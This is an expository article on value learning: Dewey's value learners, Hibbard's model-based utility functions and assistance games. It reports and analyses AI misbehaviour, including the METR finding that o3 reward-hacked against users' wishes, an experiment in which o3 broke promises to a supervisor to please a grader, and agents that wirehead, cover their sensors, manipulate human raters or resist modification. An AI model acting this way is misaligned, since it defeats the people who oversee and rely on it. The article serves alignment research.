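# Agents designed to pursue an unknown human objective: value learners, model-based utility functions and assistance games

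## What it means for an agent's goal to be whatever people want

In most of artificial intelligence, the designer gives the machine a specific goal in advance, such as winning a game, finding the cheapest route or scoring as many points as possible. In a smaller group of designs, the designer instead specifies whose wishes count, and the machine must infer from evidence what those people want and act on its best estimate. The main examples are Daniel Dewey's value learners, which assign probabilities to many possible goals; Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions, which score the states of a world model that the machine has learned; and the assistance games of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, in which a human and a robot share one reward and only the human knows what it is.

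Researchers propose such agents because people are bad at writing goals down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a very capable machine with the task of curing cancer. The machine could kidnap people for experiments or cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories. Nobody wants this, but the goal as stated doesn't rule it out. Soares quotes Russell's remark that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. Adding prohibitions helps less than one might hope, because the system still maximizes the same quantity and its search moves on to the nearest plan that the prohibitions don't cover.

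### Agents, utilities and evidence

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies the word to humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats. The agent repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation. The history, h, is the record of all actions and observations so far.

A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it needs a way to score gambles. The usual one is expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results. This is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and in symbols, for an action a and outcomes x, it reads

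EU(a | h) = Σₓ P(x | h, a) · U(x)

An action with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth nothing has an expected utility of 7. The agent computes the expected utility of each available action and takes the action with the highest. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, the designer supplies the utility function U and the machine uses it to choose its actions.

Reinforcement learning is a version of the standard model in which the agent receives a reward signal, a number that arrives alongside its observations, and learns to maximize its total reward. A reward signal is easy to confuse with a utility function, but the signal is an input, and a clever enough agent might take control of the channel that delivers it. A utility function is a rule for ranking outcomes, and it need not refer to any such channel.

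The remaining piece is Bayes' rule, which fixes how an agent should revise probabilities when it gets evidence. Before the evidence e arrives, each hypothesis has a prior probability. Each hypothesis also comes with a likelihood: the probability of seeing e if that hypothesis were true. Multiply prior by likelihood for every hypothesis, rescale so that the results sum to one, and the outcome is the posterior:

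P(H | e) = P(e | H) · P(H) / Σ P(e | H′) · P(H′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses H′. An agent's "belief" is no more than a probability of this kind. The word carries no suggestion about an inner life.

### Knowing a wish and acting on it

The expected-utility formula combines probabilities and utilities, and evidence changes only the probabilities. Suppose that U counts paperclips, and that the agent learns enough about its designers to predict, correctly, that they would be horrified to see the world turned into paperclips. This prediction may affect the agent's plans, since horrified designers might try to switch it off, but it doesn't lower the utility of a paperclip. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about what people want and still choose its actions to maximize something else.

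Soares argues that a machine that works out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly", and he compares it to people learning about natural selection. Natural selection "intended" (he cautions against taking the word literally) sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They can understand the process that made them and feel no pull to change their preferences to suit it.

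Designers have to write an agent's goal at the start, when the agent understands little or nothing. If they want the goal to be "do what we mean", they have to express that in working code at that point. The agent may one day understand human wishes better than its designers do, but it can use that understanding to work out the details of its goal only if the goal already refers to those wishes.

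Recent language models offer some evidence that the gap is real. The evidence has to come from their behaviour, because nobody wrote a utility function into them that we could inspect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that cheated on tasks while showing awareness that users did not want them to. METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

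Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, altered what a model believed. They took saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty and the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) as rewarding task completion. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to get the work done. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases it usually did what the grader was said to reward, against the leadership's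 stated preference. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, a much smaller difference.

The 87% is close to the late version's figure before it had seen any documents, so nearly all the change came from the copy that learned that the grader favored honesty. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that reading so much about honesty makes a model somewhat more honest, regardless of whose preferences the documents describe. But that effect would apply to both copies, so it can hardly explain the 78-point gap between them. Both copies had information about what the leadership wanted, but it mostly did not influence their behavior.

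This is why some designers build the reference to human wishes into the goal itself. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, recounts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an agent's goal is to realize, as far as possible, the values that Bostrom has described in an envelope. The agent doesn't know what he wrote, but it can guess, and it can improve its guesses by learning about him. It also has little reason to hurt anyone in the meantime, since it would think it fairly probable that those values forbid it. With a goal like this, learning what someone wants changes what the agent does, because the person's wishes now determine its utilities instead of being just another fact about the world. The goal itself stays the same, since learning, in Bostrom's words, "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

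Petersen gives an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that a machine cannot simply revise its final goal as it goes along. To learn is to correct oneself by feedback, and feedback requires a standard to measure errors by. The chess program AlphaZero came to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it gives up the queen in positions where doing so wins. If a machine corrected its supposedly final goal in the same way, the standard it used for the corrections would be its real final goal. Petersen himself looks for a way around this by blending a complex goal out of many simpler ones. Most of the designs in the family above are instead consistent with his argument. They hold fixed an instruction of the form "whatever these people want", and the agent learns only what that is. What the people want is the latent objective, a quantity that the agent cannot observe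 and has to infer.

### The common template

Behind the differences in notation, an agent of this kind has four parts:

1. a set of candidate utility functions U₁, U₂, and so on, each of them a possible answer to the question of what the people want;
2. a prior probability for each candidate;
3. a link from observations to candidates, which in probabilistic form is a likelihood: how probable is this observation if that candidate is the true one?
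4. a rule for choosing, which is to maximize expected utility under the posterior.

If, for simplicity, what happens after an action does not depend on which candidate is true, the rule is

EU(a | h) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h) · Σₓ P(x | h, a) · Uᵢ(x)

The inner sum is ordinary expected utility, computed as if candidate Uᵢ were right. The outer sum averages over the candidates, weighting each by its posterior probability. In Petersen's illustration, an agent that is 3% confident in U₁ and 17% confident in U₂ works for now with the blend 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + …, where the other candidates make up the remaining 80% of the weight.

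Uncertainty about the goal affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can still learn more about it. If no further evidence could arrive, the weights in that blend would never change, and the agent would behave exactly like a standard-model agent with the blend as its fixed utility function.

Researchers still use much the same template. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines its assistance games with a set of possible goal parameters, an initial probability distribution over them and a reward function that the human and robot share. It derives the likelihood of each human action from the human's policy, the full rule for how a person with a given goal would act. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses a finite list of possible preferences and lets the true one change from round to round.

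All four parts come from the designer. The machine contributes the arithmetic, its observations and often its model of how the world works. Evidence can correct the designer's mistakes in some parts better than in others. A lopsided prior does limited harm if it gives the true candidate a probability above zero, because enough informative evidence will outweigh it. A candidate with a prior of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. The same is true of a candidate that the designer left off the list.

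The link between the evidence and the candidate utility functions is harder to repair than the prior, because all evidence bears on the candidates through that link and so cannot easily expose a fault in it. Proposals that sound more automatic also need such a link. Soares describes a "do what I mean" architecture in which the machine builds a detailed model of its operator, but somebody still has to specify which part of the machine's world model is the operator and write explicit rules for extracting preferences from that part. Bostrom's version assesses the candidates against a "value criterion", a standard for which utility function counts as correct, and Petersen observes that this shifts much of the problem to specifying the criterion.

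### Tea or coffee

A small example shows how much the link matters. An office assistant is about to bring its user a drink. One of its two candidate utility functions assigns 1 to coffee and 0 to tea, and the other does the reverse. The prior gives each function a probability of 0.5, so either drink initially has an expected utility of 0.5. Then the assistant sees the user get up and walk to the coffee machine.

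Suppose the designer has written that someone who wants coffee walks to the machine with probability 0.9, and someone who wants tea with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives

P(coffee | walk) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

and the assistant brings coffee. Another designer knows that the machine stands next to the only window, where everyone goes to stretch their legs, and sets both likelihoods to 0.5. The walk then carries no information, and the posterior stays where the prior was. A third works in an office where the machine has the only hot-water tap. There, tea drinkers go and fetch their own water while coffee drinkers stay at their desks and wait, so this designer writes 0.1 for coffee and 0.9 for tea.

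| Chance of the walk if the user wants coffee | Chance of the walk if the user wants tea | Posterior for coffee | What the assistant brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | coffee |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | tea |

The user's walk, the candidates, the prior and the decision rule were the same in every row. The three assistants also share a final goal in Bostrom's sense, which is to bring what the user wants. But each maximizes a different utility function, which determines what it brings to the desk, and the difference comes entirely from two numbers that the designer entered.

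None of the three assistants can tell from the walk whether its own numbers are right. If the assistant from the hot-water office were put in a building where the first designer's numbers are true, it would calculate in advance that, by watching the user and then serving the likelier drink, it would be right 90% of the time. The first assistant would calculate the same figure. But the hot-water assistant would actually be right only 10% of the time, much worse than if it ignored the user and flipped a coin.

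More data of the same kind makes the misplaced assistant's error worse. If the user wants the same drink every day and each morning's walk is independent evidence, then after two walks the first assistant's posterior for coffee is about 0.988 and the misplaced assistant's is about 0.012. After five walks, the misplaced assistant gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of tea.

If the user pushes the cup away, a human waiter would see at once that the user doesn't want the tea. The assistant treats the push as one more observation, which shifts its posterior only as far as the designer's likelihoods for that event allow. If the designer never considered the event and gave it the same probability under both candidates, the posterior won't change and the assistant will bring tea again.

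## Utility computed from observations, and learning which utility function is right

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) presents an early design that fits this template. The paper came from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks.

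Dewey reaches his design through three rules for choosing actions. In all three, the agent exists for a fixed number of cycles, m, and in each cycle it acts and then observes. As before, h is the history so far, and h\* is a complete history of all m cycles that begins with h. To evaluate an action, the agent scores every complete history that might follow and weights each score by the history's probability. The three rules differ only in how they score histories.

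Dewey also treats the agent as a physical object that its surroundings can damage or alter. The agent's predictions therefore cover its own future decisions, including those it would make if it were damaged or altered.

### Adding up rewards

The first rule describes a reinforcement learner. The score of a history is the total reward the agent receives from the present cycle, k, to the last:

EU(a | h) = Σ P(h\* | h, a) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

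where the sum runs over all complete histories h\*.

Dewey argues that an agent trained with rewards has the goal of receiving rewards from the start, and doesn't pick up a different goal from its trainers. It will serve human goals only while that is the best way to get rewards, so the trainers must arrange the world so that rewards arrive only when people get what they want. A more intelligent agent is more useful under this arrangement, but it is also more likely to find a way to get rewards without giving people what they want.

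Some writers compare an agent that takes over its own reward supply to a person on drugs. Dewey thinks the comparison is imperfect, because pleasure satiates people and makes them less active, while the agent would keep acquiring energy, space and freedom from interference so that nobody could ever cut off its rewards.

### Scoring histories with a fixed function

The second rule, which Dewey credits to earlier work by Nick Hay, replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that takes in the whole history:

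EU(a | h) = Σ P(h\* | h, a) · U(h\*)

An observation-utility maximizer ranks possible futures with a utility function U, which can use anything in the record of actions and observations. A reinforcement learner can prefer one future to another only because the first contains more reward.

One worry is that the agent would replace U with something easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to swap its utility function for one that always returns the maximum score. Suppose, for simplicity, that its present function counts games won. After the swap, the program would have no reason to play well, so the histories that contain the command also contain fewer wins, and the present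 function gives them low scores. The altered program would rate those histories very highly, but the program chooses its actions using only its present function, so it does not type the command.

This is Dewey's argument, and Everitt and colleagues worked out what it depends on. They compared three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves at any time:

| Agent | Utility function it scores the future with | Decisions it expects after a rewrite | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main risk |
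|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | its present policy's, or the altered one's | seeks it | ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present policy's | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | its present one | the altered policy's | avoids harmful changes | resists modification |

So the agent must judge the future by its present function and also predict that a changed agent would act differently. Without that prediction, it will see no harm in the change. Dewey's agent meets both conditions, since its predictions include its own later decisions. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to will still act optimally by the original function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

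They call a closely related conclusion, that realistic agents perform well, "nearly tautological", because performance is measured by the original function. If that function was a mistake, the theorem implies that the agent will keep pursuing it. Dewey has a similar reservation. He thinks greater intelligence in such an agent would be in our interest, unless we later decide that we don't want what U specifies.

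### What the fixed function has to contain

The argument that an agent won't rewrite its utility function doesn't show that it will leave its observations alone. For example, a cleaning robot's U could count the camera frames in which no dirt is visible, which is a valid observation-utility function. The robot would have no reason to edit U, but it would have a strong reason to cover the camera lens.

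Dewey's answer is that a properly designed U would not be fooled. It would use the history to work out how probable various states of the world are, and then average over how good those states would be. He puts this in words. In symbols, with w for a possible course of events in the world and v(w) for its value, it comes to

U(h\*) = Σ P(w | h\*) · v(w)

where the sum now runs over the w. The robot's own actions are part of the history, so the record shows it hanging up the cloth. A good U would treat every frame after that as worthless evidence about the floor, and the trick would gain the robot nothing.

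The protection comes entirely from P(w | h\*), which the designer also has to write. Dewey requires U to account for the reliability of the sensors, infer distant events from local observations, distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently, and assign them proportionate utilities. The designer therefore needs a method for interpreting every possible stream of data and a full account of what matters to people before switching the agent on, whereas the reward rule required control over the circumstances in which rewards arrived.

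### Learning the function

Reinforcement learning had at least seemed to spare designers this work, and Dewey wanted to recover the advantage. His value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each candidate given any history:

EU(a | h) = Σ P(h\* | h, a) · Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h\*) · Uᵢ(h\*)

The candidates' probabilities depend on the complete history h\*, and therefore on evidence that the agent has not yet seen. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why this matters with the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which for a small penalty.

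Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and looking up the address subtracts 0.1. If the drone scored every future with its present half-and-half mixture, flying straight to either place would be worth 0.5. Looking first and then flying to the right place would be worth only 0.4, because the mixture would still value either destination at 0.5, so the drone would never look. Under Dewey's rule, the drone scores each future with the probabilities it would have by the end of that future. The lookup reveals where the customer is, so looking and then flying there is worth 0.9, while guessing is still worth 0.5.

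The same post notes that the value learner is itself an observation-utility maximizer. If V(h\*) is the inner sum, Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h\*) · Uᵢ(h\*), then the agent maximizes the expected value of V, and V is a fixed function of the history. The argument against rewriting therefore applies here too, and the agent has no more reason to tamper with its pool of candidates than the chess program had to type the command. This also fits Petersen's point that learning needs a fixed standard, since the designer fixes V at the start and the agent learns by updating the probabilities of the candidates within it.

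The designer supplies both ingredients of V. One is the pool of candidate utility functions. Leaving the agent uncertain about human wishes means the designer does not have to choose among the candidates, but the designer still has to build them. Each candidate is a function of complete histories, so it must account for unreliable sensors and distant events, just as the single U did. The candidates' scores must also be on a common scale, since the rule adds them together.

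The other ingredient is P(Uᵢ | h\*), which links observations to wishes. The two numbers that determined whether the office assistant brought tea or coffee would belong here. *Learning What to Value* claims in its abstract that its agents can learn whichever utility function is right, provided someone tells them what counts as evidence for it. But the paper gives no example of such a distribution or of a pool, and its conclusion calls their design "crucial and nontrivial".

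The design does change the role of feedback. If the feedback is a user's approval, a reward maximizer pursues the approval itself, while a value learner uses it as evidence of what to pursue. Forged approval is useless to the value learner as long as it doesn't affect P(Uᵢ | h\*). Dewey adds in a footnote that the agent cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of a candidate utility function if P obeys the axioms of probability, though this needs a stronger condition than he states.

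No real machine can search all complete histories, and the natural shortcut of looking only N steps ahead creates another difficulty. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, an agent that does this will want to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on.

A reply under the post explains this with a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan due after that and plans to spend it all on pleasure. Then he realizes that in two years he will care about the three years from then, and will spend his time worrying about repayment. By his present standards, he should stop his future self from worrying. Dewey's full rule avoids the problem because every cycle looks ahead to the same final moment, m. With a moving window, the agent's standard changes over time, so the same reasoning that led it to protect its utility function now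 gives it a motive to interfere with its future self.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

An agent wireheads when it gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score. The researcher Abram Demski divides this danger into two parts, and in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) he calls the part that observation-utility maximizers solve the "easy problem".

Suppose engineers have put a good utility calculation in a box. They could attach the box to a reinforcement learner, which would learn to predict the box's output and plan to make that output high. This agent would favor a plan to break open the box and fix its output at the maximum. Alternatively, the engineers could have the agent score each plan it considers using the box as it is now. The plan to break the box would then get a poor score, because the intact box would evaluate it.

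Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. We use the word "Paris" when we say that Paris has about two million inhabitants, and mention it when we say that "Paris" has five letters. The reinforcement learner maximizes whatever the phrase "the function in the box" may come to refer to, while the observation-utility maximizer maximizes the function itself.

The hard problem arises when nobody can build the right utility function into the agent. Human judgment is the main case, because no one has written it as code. The agent has to refer to it indirectly, for example as "whatever would satisfy this person", and that description would still apply if the agent manipulated the person into being easy to satisfy. *Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it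 would have positive expected utility, the design has a problem, even if the AI's only task is to identify handwritten nines.

Demski doubts that Dewey's uncertainty over utility functions solves the hard problem, or at least finds it unclear how to set up the uncertainty so that it would. Dewey left this same gap by not specifying P(Uᵢ | h\*).

Putting the utility function in the box may not be enough either, if the agent can't compute it. In one of Demski's examples, an AI's utility function is defined by what an idealized human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate this society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. The imagined society might build a simulation of the real world to help it decide, and that simulation might contain an exact copy of the AI. The AI could reason that its copy will make the same decisions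 it does. If the copy could break out and take over the deliberations, the AI could then choose to make the society's verdict as easy to satisfy as possible. The case is far-fetched, but it shows how an agent uncertain about its own utility function might gain some control over what that function turns out to be.

### Do reinforcement learners maximize reward?

Dewey's case for replacing reinforcement learning rests on his claim that reinforcement learners, "by definition, act to maximize their expected observed rewards". In the comments on Demski's original post about the two problems, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that this is false of reinforcement learning in general. In his view, the training process uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. A network rewarded for making diamonds may learn to pursue diamonds and never pursue reward. He argued that if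 this happens before the network learns how its training works, there may be almost no reward-seeking left for later training to strengthen.

Demski accepted the point about definitions and called Dewey's statement a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. He explained the concern by comparing two equally competent versions of a model, one that aims at what the designers meant and one that aims at the process that actually assigns the rewards. Whenever the two aims call for different actions, the second version gets at least as much reward as the first, so no feedback from that process can select against it. He also doubted, with low confidence, that the order of events in training matters as much as Turner supposed, because deep networks seem to behave as though all the hypotheses were present from the beginning.

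Part of the disagreement is about which systems the word covers. The agent in Dewey's first rule searches through possible futures for the one with the most reward, and his statement is true of that agent. Turner develops his view in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a September 2023 note, he restricted it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly from its rewards without planning through a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the writer gwern, who maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

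For trained networks the question is empirical, and the experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives some support to each side. The late version of o3 mostly did what it had learned that the grader rewarded, but the earlier version did this far less. That difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that such networks seek reward by definition. But the tendency grew during training, as one would expect from Demski's argument. Following a grader's preferences is still some way short of seizing control of the grader.

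Turner also thought designers could do without schemes like Dewey's. He expected skilful training on human feedback to give an agent good values directly, without a formal account of how to identify those values. Demski answered that such an account helps designers notice what their training leaves out. For instance, they might train an AI on examples in which tampering with its own reward circuits counts as wrong. Trying first to write down what the AI should learn would help them see that none of those examples discourages it from manipulating people.

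## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

A well-designed version of Dewey's fixed utility function would assign no value to pictures from a covered camera, but only because its designer had worked out in advance how to infer the state of the world from any possible record. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed that the agent learn to make this inference itself.

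He took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he thinks they are reasonably happy. Since he can't see or hear them, this judgement is about the dogs in his mental model of the house. If he watches a film, what he sees changes completely, but his opinion of how the dogs are doing stays the same.

### Two steps

The agent first looks for the best explanation of its history. A world model in this design is a program, q, that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations, partly at random, while passing through internal states that the agent never sees. Given the history h, the agent picks

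q̂ = argmax_q P(h | q) · P(q)

which is the program with the largest product of likelihood and prior. The prior is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it.

Hibbard gives the example of a program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, this program's likelihood is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin has a likelihood of 0.125, so the agent would choose it as its model if it were even one bit shorter. After a thousand observations, 800 of them ones, a small difference in length would no longer matter.

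The agent then computes utility from the hidden states of the model it has picked:

U(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q̂) · u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states and u(h, z) is its value. The formula has the same form as a well-built version of Dewey's function, but the probabilities come from a model the agent has learned. Since the agent starts without a good model, it spends a training period exploring and then switches to this utility function.

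### An agent that could fool itself

Hibbard wanted to show that such an agent would not feed itself false observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that a reinforcement learner would do so if it had a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite what it observes.

In his second example, the environment contains a hidden variable, s, which is either true or false. Every fourth step, s takes a new random value and keeps it for the next three steps. The agent guesses the next value of s, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's only observation, o, normally shows s, but the agent can flip a switch that makes o show whatever the agent chooses.

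An agent that keeps watching and has learned the timing is certain to guess right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its expected utility per step is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the switch on, it never learns the new values, and its expected utility drops to 0.5. The result would be different if the utility function rewarded correct guesses about o, because the agent could then set o to "true" and guess "true" forever.

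| What the agent must guess | Expected utility if it keeps watching | Expected utility if it feeds itself false observations |
|---|---|---|
| the observation, o | 0.875 | 1 |
| the hidden variable, s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent can learn by experimenting that s and o are different things. If it flips the switch for a step or two and then releases it, o goes back to its earlier value. Something other than o must have stored that value, so a good model needs a separate variable for it.

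Observing s is useful here only because s keeps changing unpredictably. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model could predict s forever without observing it, so it would have no reason to prefer true observations to false ones. Even in his example, the agent needs only one true observation in every four steps, just after s takes its new value, and false observations on the other three would do it no harm. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly.

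Randomness alone is not quite enough to make an agent seek accurate information, though. Hibbard's examples reward correct guesses, so accuracy raises utility directly. Suppose instead that utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy, and that the agent's model gives this a probability of 0.7. If the agent can't affect his health, its expected utility is 0.7 whether it checks on him or not. Checking raises expected utility only if the agent might act on the result, such as by calling a doctor. Forging his test results wouldn't help in either case, just as covering the lens wouldn't help a cleaning robot with a well-built utility function. Hibbard says that he has argued from examples and has not proved the result for any broad class of agents.

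### Matching a description to a model that doesn't exist yet

Hibbard uses John Smith's health as an example of a goal. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so nobody knows which part of the model will represent John Smith, or whether any part will represent his health. The designer can only write a specification, which might include a name and address, photographs, recordings or a mathematical description. Once the agent has a model, an algorithm searches it for a structure that matches the specification, then binds the specification to that structure. Hibbard assumes such an algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work.

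How much the designer can specify depends on what they already know about the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

1. The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and can program both the model and the utility function from the start.
2. The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world here.
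3. The designer knows nothing about the environment, and a model-based utility function is impossible.

He doubts that other designs would do better in the third case. Designing a reinforcement learner also requires a lot of prior knowledge about the environment, though it may seem to require none, because the designer assumes that the reward accurately indicates what the agent should do.

In the second case the match can fail. The model may contain nothing that fits the specification, in which case the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. The model may also contain several things that fit, such as two men called John Smith. And if the agent keeps learning, as Hibbard thinks it often should, the specification may come to fit a different structure from the one it fitted before.

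A wrong match may be worse than any of these, because the agent might have no sign of the mistake. If the algorithm bound "healthy" to John Smith's medical records, the agent would have a usable goal, but it would work on improving the records instead of his health. Errors in the model itself can also do damage. Hibbard imagines an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

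In Hibbard's design, the specification links the thing the designer had in mind to the agent's learned model. It has to give the agent a rule for recognizing that thing in a model that no person designed. Dewey's value learner instead needs a rule for how observations change the probability of each candidate utility function.

### When the agent's concepts change

A specification that matches well at first can stop matching when the agent replaces its model. Peter de Blanc examined this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the model that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. For instance, an agent trained in classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement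 of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it has no obvious way to score that model's states.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into old ones. A map φ gives, for each state s′ of the new model, a probability for each state s of the old model, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

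He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new central position about equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as one would hope.

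This goal was easy to translate because the right-hand end looks different from everywhere else. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. With de Blanc's map, the five new positions would have utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to the fourth. That position is still one step from the right-hand end, but it is now three steps from the left-hand end instead of two. In the old corridor, "one step from the right" and "two steps from the left" described the same position, so the designer didn't need to say which one mattered. With the map, the choice depends on the structure of the two models, which contains no information about what the designer wanted.

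De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it is impractical for large ones.

Hibbard regards a utility function computed from an imperfect model as an approximation to what the designers intended, so he wants the agent to recompute it as the model improves. But the agent chooses its actions using the current approximation, and it might calculate that it would score better by that standard if it removed these updates from its program. The same reasoning kept the chess program from swapping its utility function for an easier one, but here it would preserve the errors in the approximation.

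### From hidden facts to human wishes

The goals described so far don't depend on what anyone wants. An agent with the goal of keeping John Smith healthy would pursue it even if he would rather smoke. In later work, Hibbard made human wishes the hidden facts that the agent must infer, using the learned model to predict how people would rate possible futures.

There is a chicken-and-egg problem, since learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a second paper from 2012, splits the work between two agents. The first only observes and reports a model. Many separate, less capable AIs talk with people in the meantime, one person each, so that the model can be based on real interactions. The second agent acts in the world, and scores a possible future z by putting it to simulated people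 inside the model:

u(z) = (1/N) · Σ_d r_d(z)

where N is the number of people and r_d(z) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that the simulated version of person d gives to that future.

Hibbard has the simulated people of the present explore a visualization of the imagined future and rate it, so the agent can't improve the ratings by changing people later. He first considers asking each simulated person, at the end of that future, how satisfied they are, but the agent could then raise its score by altering people to make them easier to please.

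This spares the designer from having to define health or happiness, but it adds other jobs. As Hibbard describes the design, somebody has to:

- list the people who count, and decide who answers for young children (he suggests parents or guardians);
- build the system that shows the futures and asks for ratings;
- decide how to combine the ratings, where he favors a curve that gives more weight to raising low ones;
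- choose a score for people who have died. He picks zero, because leaving them out of the average could give the agent a reason to let unhappy people die.

The designer also has to decide when the agent should update the ratings. If it never does, it will keep serving the values people had when it was switched on, which Hibbard compares to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries. If it uses people's future ratings, it again has a reason to change the people who give them. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), Hibbard suggests using up-to-date ratings but giving zero value to any action that raises them by changing the raters. To detect such actions, the agent compares how people from before and after an action would rate the same events. This would rule out drugging people into contentment, but it might also rule out giving them music lessons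 that led them to rate the same concerts more highly. The agent also has to generalize correctly from past actions to new ones, and Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would.

Hibbard's method relies on the assumption that a simulated person's rating of a visualized future shows what the real person wants. He concedes that looking at a future is different from living in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

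### Values that depend on a person's own model

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) begins with an example that would be a problem for any such system. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but it doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without it. If some pictures do show mass graves, probably in news reports, and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

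Wentworth argues that it is hard even to define the obvious remedy, which is for the AI to pursue what people actually value instead of their estimates of it. People value things they can't observe directly, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. This happiness is a variable in a person's model of the world, inferred from other evidence or simply assumed to exist. Human values are therefore functions of variables in people's own models, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone might want ghosts to really be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

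Wentworth describes an AI that can use either the person's model of the world, which may make bad predictions, or its own, better model, in which the things the person cares about may not be defined. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world or in the AI's model, if any, correspond to those in the person's model, and what "correspond" means.

This makes Hibbard's matching problem harder. He allowed for an agent that finds no match and keeps learning so that it might find one. An agent with a specification for ghosts could keep learning forever without finding a match, because the fault is in the designer's original concept.

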